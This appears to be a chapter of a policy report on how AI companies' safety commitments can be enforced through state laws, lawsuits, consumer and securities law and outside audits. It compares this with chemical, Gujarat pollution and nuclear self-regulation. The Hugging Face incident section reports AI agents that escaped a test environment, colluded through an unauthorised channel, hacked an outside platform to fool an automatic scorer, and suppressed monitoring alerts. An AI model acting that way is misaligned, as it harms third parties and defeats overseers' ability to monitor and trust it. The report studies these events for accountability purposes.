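New York has spent the autumn building a regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Large developers must register by 1 January and pay a share of the office's costs. The law requires this payment, so they can't withhold it if they dislike a decision. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that developers will have to summarise the risks of internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated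 AI enforcement unit on 17 November. DIGIT can also write rules that require more reporting. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), the governor is considering further changes to the law, including emergency shutdown mechanisms for out-of-control models.

The state is also addressing the problem of expertise. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced models and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, so an assessor would want to know whether any donors have a stake in AI companies.

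To get agreement on its RAISE Act, New York dropped two provisions that would have been more useful. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required an annual independent audit and given state officials unredacted copies of companies' safety protocols, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law and signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

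Illinois has since become the first state to require annual audits, in a law signed on 6 July 2026. The auditors will check whether companies followed their frameworks. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk from January 2027, but the audits and most other duties start only in 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the state's emergency agency and Attorney General will receive the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries.

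The federal government may override all three state laws before the first audit. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs the courts or Congress. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but, as Gallagher points out, it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace them. SB 53, under its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of early December New York was still preparing to enforce its law from January.

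### Whether a law can rest on rules that companies write

Supporters say these laws turn promises into duties without fixing standards too early. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose argument Gallagher summarises, thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should therefore take the lead. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes a similar strategy of starting with structured transparency and using the evidence to design later regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have followed it.

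The laws do close some gaps, as their supporters say. A large developer must now publish a framework, which several signatories of the Seoul commitments declined to do. If it breaks a specific promise in that framework, an official with no stake in the company can take it to court. It also can no longer change the framework without telling anyone.

Critics reply that the company still writes the rule and decides whether it has complied. The law firm Davis Polk warns that the duty to follow published practices creates "an additional source of compliance risk". A cautious lawyer might conclude that each commitment adds a risk of fines if it is specific, and that it is safest to file a framework with few specific promises.

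Companies' actions since then fit this prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for the law, and xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty. Each company may have had other reasons, but its legal document seems to demand less than another promise it had made.

Ball's argument is a good reason for a legislature not to set the pass mark on a virology test, but a much weaker reason to let the company decide whether its model passed. It also doesn't justify letting a framework omit who must act, by what date and what triggers the duty. A law could require companies to specify these things without fixing any technical standard.

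Audits like those in Illinois would deal with the problem of companies grading themselves. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic supported the bill. Gallagher worries instead that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework because it is so easy to follow. Both could be right, since an auditor has to decide what is appropriate if a company promises "appropriate" measures, and has almost nothing to check if the company promises very little.

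A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May is meant to address this. An outside verifier would report each year on whether the company had followed its framework, whether redactions were lawful, and whether the company's public statements contradicted the findings. The verifier would also report where the framework was too unclear to check, and would publish a summary itself. The company couldn't make payment depend on the result, and from 2029 it could hire only verifiers accredited by the state. The bill would meet most of the tests for checkability and independence, though the company would still choose its verifier. A second bill in the New York State Senate would have DIGIT set minimum standards for the frameworks. Both bills were still in committee in June.

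The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from July, is more ambitious. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are *adequate*, which compliance audits do not cover. The bill resembles an idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. An assessor could tell a company that it had kept its promise but that the promise was too weak. The assessor would need a standard of adequacy, however, and if AI companies had the main say in writing it, they would still be setting their own rules.

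## What can follow from a broken promise

When a regulator, auditor or watchdog concludes that a company broke a safety promise, the consequences depend on who acts on that conclusion. The company can avoid some more easily than others.

| Consequence | Who imposes it | What triggers it | Can the company prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reputation, customers or staff | The press, buyers, employees | People learn of the breach and care about it | Partly, by disclosing little |
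| Statutory fine | A court or regulator | The company breaks a legal duty, such as following its own published framework | Often, by relaxing the framework first |
| Suit over a misleading statement | A state attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission, sometimes private groups | A claim about safety was false or left out something important | Yes, by making only accurate or very vague claims |
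| Public nuisance suit | Usually a state or city | The company's conduct endangers many people | Only by changing its conduct |
| Shareholder claim | Investors | A false statement inflated the share price, and investors lost money | Largely, by warning investors accurately |
| Court order | A judge | Someone wins a suit or the parties settle | Not once the judge has issued it, though the company can bargain over a settlement |

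A company can avoid several of these consequences without becoming any safer, for example by publishing less. The main exception is the nuisance suit, which concerns what the company did, regardless of what it promised. California is now bringing one against OpenAI, together with a claim over misleading statements.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record, the company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The models had left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

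OpenAI said in that announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) takes a fuller, less flattering timeline from OpenAI's later report. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

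OpenAI shut down the unreleased prototype involved and put stricter controls on its research systems, which slowed its research. It also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and briefed its Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were still demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He also said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

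OpenAI asked METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to investigate. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

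METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. A more serious limit was that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine the period from 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach had begun in May. The public therefore learned about the earlier warning signs mostly from OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day, 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, since it was the kind of evidence a state would look for to argue that OpenAI should have seen the attack coming.

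### California's lawsuit

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI two days before the reports appeared. Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15 states seeking information, according to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September covering cybersecurity incidents and risks beyond the Hugging Face attack, and he announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026).

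Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls this the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims.

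The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He says these statements misled people because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He also alleges that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

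The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court could accept this argument even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In his public statement, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI's figure is for losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. The complaint also describes other serious cases, including access to a foreign government's databases of health information and an attack that gave agents administrator-level access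 to OpenAI's critical systems.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes could include monitoring systems and secure environments. He also wants OpenAI to return money or property and give up profits it gained through unfair competition, and to pay a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

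OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. Other labs do have the problem, and Anthropic's models have also hacked real websites during tests. That may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than the industry norm, but it does not show that any particular statement OpenAI made about its safeguards was true.

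No court has ruled on either claim.

### How a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

Imagine that a company writes on its website, "We monitor every test of a dangerous model." Even if no law obliged it to monitor the tests or to say so, a state can sue over the sentence if three things are true:

1. The sentence makes a claim about facts. "We monitor every test" does, while "we take safety seriously" hardly does.
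2. The claim was false, or left out something that made it misleading.
3. It was likely to mislead the people who would read it.

This makes the company answerable for the truth of its statement, which is not quite the same as having to keep its promise. If the company announces that it will monitor only half its tests from next month, it may be acting recklessly, but it hasn't deceived anybody. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, published with reasons, would be much harder to challenge on these grounds than a false statement that the old safeguards were still running. A promise is also harder to sue over than a description of current practice, because a company that changes its mind may have been sincere when it made the promise.

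Some plaintiffs want companies to keep their promises, not just make truthful statements. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii describes a suit to make OpenAI restore earlier commitments, including one to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research. The plaintiff argues that OpenAI should follow standards it has publicly endorsed. But a pledge to the whole world usually isn't a contract with any particular person, so someone who wants a court to enforce it first needs a legal right to have it carried out.

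Four non-profits have sued five AI companies together under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund filed its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in November with Public Citizen and two other groups. The complaint names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and seeks a court order, not money. Much of its opening argument consists of the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. The non-profits argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and know it.

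### The same route under federal consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a false safety claim without an AI-specific law. The privacy group EPIC (2024) relied on this section in an earlier complaint to the FTC about OpenAI.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. These records would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The agency has not said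 whether it has found a violation.

The federal route has two weaknesses. First, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5. It normally seeks an order, and can seek fines if the company violates it. Second, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. An assessor should count his role there against the FTC's independence, though it has not stopped the agency from investigating.

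### What shareholders can claim

Anthropic went public in November, so its investors may now also be able to sue over a misleading safety statement, mainly under two federal laws. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. For later statements, investors would normally sue under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They would have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it or on a share price that reflected it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

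For example, Anthropic might tell investors that its biological-weapons filters run on every platform when its managers know they don't. If a newspaper revealed the gap and the share price fell, people who had bought shares between the false statement and the newspaper report could claim for their losses. A 1% fall in the value of a company worth $1 trillion is $10 billion, or 10,000 times the largest fine for one violation of California's SB 53. The damages would be smaller than the total fall in value, because most shareholders would have bought before the false statement.

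Anthropic can protect itself with honest warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund notes in its complaint that Anthropic told prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. After such a warning, investors would struggle to argue that the company hid the general danger. But a warning that safeguards might fail can mislead investors if the company knows that they have already failed.

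Securities law protects investors, so it offers nothing to an organisation whose systems an AI agent attacked. It also does little when investors don't care about the broken promise. If the share price does not fall after a company admits it broke a promise, investors have no loss to claim. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a case without proving a loss, but it still has to show that the falsehood would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

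OpenAI may face similar claims. It filed for a stock-market listing in June, days before the news that several states had subpoenaed it over possible harm to users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

### How large a penalty would have to be

A $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The company took in $17 billion over that quarter's 92 days, or about $128,000 a minute.

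The chance of escaping punishment lowers the expected fine further. If *p* is the chance that the state catches the company and *F* is the fine, the expected cost of breaking the promise is *p* × *F*. With a 50% chance of being caught and a $1 million fine, that is $500,000. A company that cared only about money would break the promise whenever it expected to gain more than this.

The gain could easily be larger. Suppose that finishing a promised test would delay a model by a week, costing the company 5% of a week's revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that is about $65 million. A fine with a 50% chance of being imposed would have to exceed $130 million to outweigh that gain.

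The table applies the same calculation to other penalties.

| Penalty | Total | Expected cost at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 at the maximum | $1 million | $500,000 |
| 80 violations at $2,500 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| The same 80, charged to both named defendants | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| 80 violations at $10,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| EU maximum of 3% of turnover, for a company with $68 billion a year | $2.04 billion | $1.02 billion |

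The $10,000 figure is the most Florida is seeking per violation in a suit over ChatGPT filed in June, according to PPC Land (2026). The $68 billion figure is Anthropic's third-quarter rate multiplied by four.

The California figures depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Eighty losses of control would not necessarily count as 80 violations. The court might find that some broke no law, or it might count each misleading statement or each person who received one. A million violations at $2,500 each, for instance, would come to $2.5 billion.

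Making OpenAI give up its profits would avoid some of this counting, because the amount would depend on what it had gained. But giving up the gain isn't enough to deter a company that might not be caught. In the example of the delayed model, a company with a 50% chance of losing its $65 million would still expect to keep half of it, so the court would need to add another $65 million in penalties to remove the incentive. Bonta would also have to connect particular profits to unsafe tests, which may be difficult for a prototype that OpenAI never sold.

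A court order could matter more than any of these sums. If a judge forbade certain tests until OpenAI had working monitoring, OpenAI could not treat the order as a minor business expense. It also could not amend the order as it amends its Preparedness Framework, and a judge could punish it for disobeying. But a contested case can take years, and OpenAI releases several models a year, so an order might come long after the tests that prompted the suit.

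The calculation leaves out executives' motives other than the company's profit. In its suit, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, and a chief executive may fear personal liability more than a fine the company can earn back in minutes. Executives may also want to avoid hurting people, though a company whose leaders already feel that way has less need of a penalty.

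### Whether reputation makes up the difference

Embarrassment has had some effect. Five weeks after critics began demanding details about the Hugging Face attack, two long reports were public. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing similar incidents, in which it said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". It soon disclosed that its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with US government websites. OpenAI may have done much of this anyway, but public pressure made it harder for the company to stay silent, and the publicity helped to bring in the attorneys general.

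Less publicized broken and withdrawn promises had milder consequences for the companies. xAI received bad press after releasing a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, and it later dropped the limit. Critics attacked Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause, but investors still bought its shares nine months later. Some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI resigned in the autumn, mainly over their companies' direction rather than one broken commitment.

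It is hard to find a customer or investor who left over any of these promises. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This shows that Anthropic's rewrite in February did not scare investors away from the industry. It is little evidence of how they reacted to the Hugging Face attack, which became public only weeks before the report.

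A company that grows after breaking a promise may still have lost business, because it might have grown faster if it had kept its word. But we have good reason to expect customers to react weakly, since businesses choose a model for its capabilities and price, while much of the danger falls on strangers. Hugging Face, for example, was not harmed by a product it had bought, so it could not have protected itself by choosing another supplier.

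### Whether liability makes companies promise less

The risk of fines already gives companies a reason to file vague frameworks, and suits like California's could also discourage them from saying much about safety anywhere else. The complaint uses OpenAI's assurances as evidence that it misled people, and the company's admissions as evidence that those assurances were false. It cites the 80-odd losses of control and OpenAI's report in October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The non-profits' suit also uses executives' frank warnings as evidence against their companies. A developer that had never looked for such problems would have left its opponents with less evidence to cite.

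The prospect of enforcement would do harm if it led companies to stop publishing specific promises and test results, because outsiders would have less to check, but it would help if companies stopped making claims they knew to be false. If a company would withdraw a promise on learning that someone could enforce it, that promise was always of little use to the people relying on it.

Dropping liability would let companies mislead people with little consequence. It would be better to discourage them from staying silent. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, and nuisance claims help because a company cannot avoid them by promising nothing.

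The law can also reward a company for reporting its own failures. Suppose a company discovers a breach nobody else knows about, and there is a 25% chance that someone will expose it if the company says nothing. If the penalty is $1 million whether the company reports the breach or is caught hiding it, silence costs only $250,000 on average. If reporting still carries a $1 million penalty, the penalty for hiding the breach must be more than $4 million to make reporting cheaper, since 25% of $4 million is $1 million.

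If California wins, the judge could apply this reasoning by setting low penalties for incidents that OpenAI reported promptly and in detail, and much higher ones for any it concealed. Other developers would then have less reason to see OpenAI's disclosures as a mistake.

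## What other industries show about self-governance

AI companies have made public safety commitments only since 2023, so it is too early to tell whether holding them to account changes what they do. Chemical companies, Indian factories and nuclear operators have regulated themselves or paid others to check them for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results.

| Arrangement | Information | Forum | Consequences | What happened |
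|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, a US chemical industry programme, in the 1990s | Companies' self-assessments | A trade association run by chemical executives | Expulsion, which it never used | Members cut pollution no faster than non-members |
| Responsible Care with outside auditors, from 2005 | Audits of management systems | Auditors and the association | Loss of membership, in principle | No detectable effect on emissions or accidents |
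| Pollution audits in Gujarat, India | Readings by auditors whom the plants hired | A state regulator that distrusted the audits | Fines, closure or loss of electricity | Auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings |
| The same audits after an experimental reform | Readings by randomly assigned auditors, with rechecks | The same regulator | The same penalties | False passes fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest plants polluted less |
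| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, US | Inspections by experienced operators | Other operators, with a federal regulator behind them | Peer pressure, trouble getting insurance, shutdown by the regulator | Safety improved, but nobody can isolate the institute's share |

### A chemical industry promise without outside checks

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the US public viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% a decade earlier, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, an environmental and safety programme that every member had to adopt.

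According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the programme left much to its members. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's codes contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by the chief executive.

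King and Lenox could test the programme because US law makes larger plants report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they are members. They used reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their sector, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members.

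The companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This test was weak because few companies joined or left after 1990. Still, neither method showed any benefit from membership.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this problem by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join Responsible Care, which would also make the owner's plant in Louisiana a member, although nothing in Louisiana had changed. If members' plants still polluted more than similar non-members' plants, the programme itself was more likely to be the cause.

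The published results cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%, enough to cancel nearly four years of the industry's normal improvement. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, with fewer plants, found increases of 7–9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. But no version of the analysis found that the programme reduced members' pollution on average.

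King and Lenox suggest that membership could make things worse because outsiders who can't see how well a company manages its pollution may take membership as a sign that it does so responsibly. A dirty company can then join, look much like a clean one, and face less pressure to improve. A safety framework could do the same for a careless AI developer if outsiders give the developer credit for having one without checking what the developer does.

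Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also estimated that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, self-governance works best where the harm would also hurt the company.

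The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half during the period that King and Lenox studied, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that Responsible Care had not caused. The American Chemistry Council's leaflet *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Readers can't tell whether the programme caused this fall without knowing how much non-members' emissions fell over the same years.

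### Adding auditors to Responsible Care

The association responded to criticism by changing the programme. In 2002 its representative pointed to a modernised management system and a new security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members also needed certificates from independent, accredited auditors, who visited their headquarters and plants.

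Researchers could not detect a benefit from this change, which looks like the repair that critics of AI companies ask for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' and non-members' emissions before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

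The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them, not whether it had reached a particular level of emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, a draft of the emissions study). Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedural commitments has the same limit.

Another possible reason is that non-members already had to do much of what the auditors were checking, because by 2002 US laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Certifying management systems can still be useful. The draft also reviews research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and the two studies described there as the most systematic found that certified plants cut pollution more than others.

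### Who pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had required outside pollution audits since 1996. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, could strike them off for false reports, and barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row.

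But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 for an audit that would typically have cost about $800 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a package of four changes:

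1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, whatever they reported.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

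The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat some readings at those plants too. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

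Across all pollutants, the reform made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied. This makes it unlikely that the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' past violations.

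Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Better information probably affected the worst polluters most because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

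This is the strongest evidence in the chapter because the researchers assigned the reform at random. But they tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The auditors' readings rose sharply when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the payments helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one the plants or auditors might have learned to influence the people doing the rechecks.

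### The best case for self-regulation

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US nuclear operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. INPO's inspections are separate from the international safeguards that Rost rated "strong", which are meant to stop countries from diverting nuclear material to weapons.

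In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees credits self-regulation with surprising success in transforming the nuclear power industry's safety standards and operations. The title describes the operators' position after the Three Mile Island accident, when a disaster at one plant could have ruined them all. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, included experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO showed chief executives a ranking of performers from best to worst in a closed session each year, so those at the bottom had to face the people whose businesses their plants endangered.

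INPO could also rely on more than embarrassment. The blogger Jack Devanney, who has little respect for the federal inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), emphasises insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any one plant, and he argues that an operator outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, give the regulator more credit and call it, in his words, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then make its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox add that the industry had few companies and that government regulation reduced competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a careless rival.

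Researchers can't tell from the evidence whether the insurers or the regulator mattered more, because every operator faced both. They also can't tell how much INPO added, because almost every nuclear operator joined at about the same time, while the NRC was changing its own rules. With Responsible Care, researchers could compare members with non-members.

INPO did not catch everything either. In 2002, more than twenty years after INPO was founded, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving about a quarter of an inch of metal. Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island, and that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor.

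INPO is also a weaker example of public accountability than of accountability in general, because its rankings are for executives and the public has to rely on the NRC. The two bodies cooperate closely, and prepared the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019) together. This gives the regulator expert help, but an assessor should also ask whether it makes the regulator slower to criticise.

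### Which companies keep a promise to police themselves

The nuclear case suggests that self-regulation needs a regulator to back it up. Short and Toffel (2010) tested a similar idea in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, which studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors.

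Facilities were also more likely to keep their promises when they had made them without an explicit threat of punishment. This complicates the case for harsh enforcement, since a company that promises only to escape a penalty may do the minimum. But facilities with poor compliance records, which most need to change, were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can use a company's good intentions but cannot replace deterrent enforcement.

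An assessor can apply the finding about past records to AI companies. A new promise from a developer that has broken earlier ones deserves less trust than the same promise from a developer that has kept them.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform worked partly because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare its reading with the auditor's. No such instrument exists for an AI model's safety. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for the day. Unannounced rechecks made this harder, but surprise helps less with a model that can detect a test from its content.

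A company's accident record is a poor substitute for measuring its performance. King and Lenox chose not to judge chemical companies by their accidents because these were too rare to reveal much about any one company. The catastrophes that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened at all, so a clean record reveals even less about an AI company.

But the Gujarat design needs only modest changes to check simpler claims, such as whether a company finished a test before a release. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of an AI company surely would. With so few qualified evaluators, random assignment might mean choosing among only three or four groups. The rechecks would still be useful, because an auditor who knows someone may repeat the work has a reason to do it properly.

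The nuclear model is harder to copy. Frontier AI has few developers, as nuclear power had few operators, and a scandal at one can damage the reputation of all. But Responsible Care's members also shared a reputation when the program began, and King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a reputation by improving public perception without fixing the problem. AI developers don't share the cost of accidents as nuclear operators did, and a careful developer may fall behind its rivals. Inspectors drawn from rival developers would also see the research secrets that each company most wants to protect.

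A law could make AI developers share the cost of one another's disasters, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor owners. Each would then have a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Without such a law, disciplining a careless developer falls mainly to the government. Similarly, Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective industry programmes use the threat of government regulation, or pressure from non-governmental organisations, to discipline their members.

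Gujarat's experience also suggests that honest audits would change AI companies' behaviour only if the companies expected consequences. A developer facing a fine equal to eight minutes of its revenue has as little to fear from an audit as a Gujarat plant slightly over the pollution limit.

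## The White House Accord of September 2026 assessed, and what would repair it

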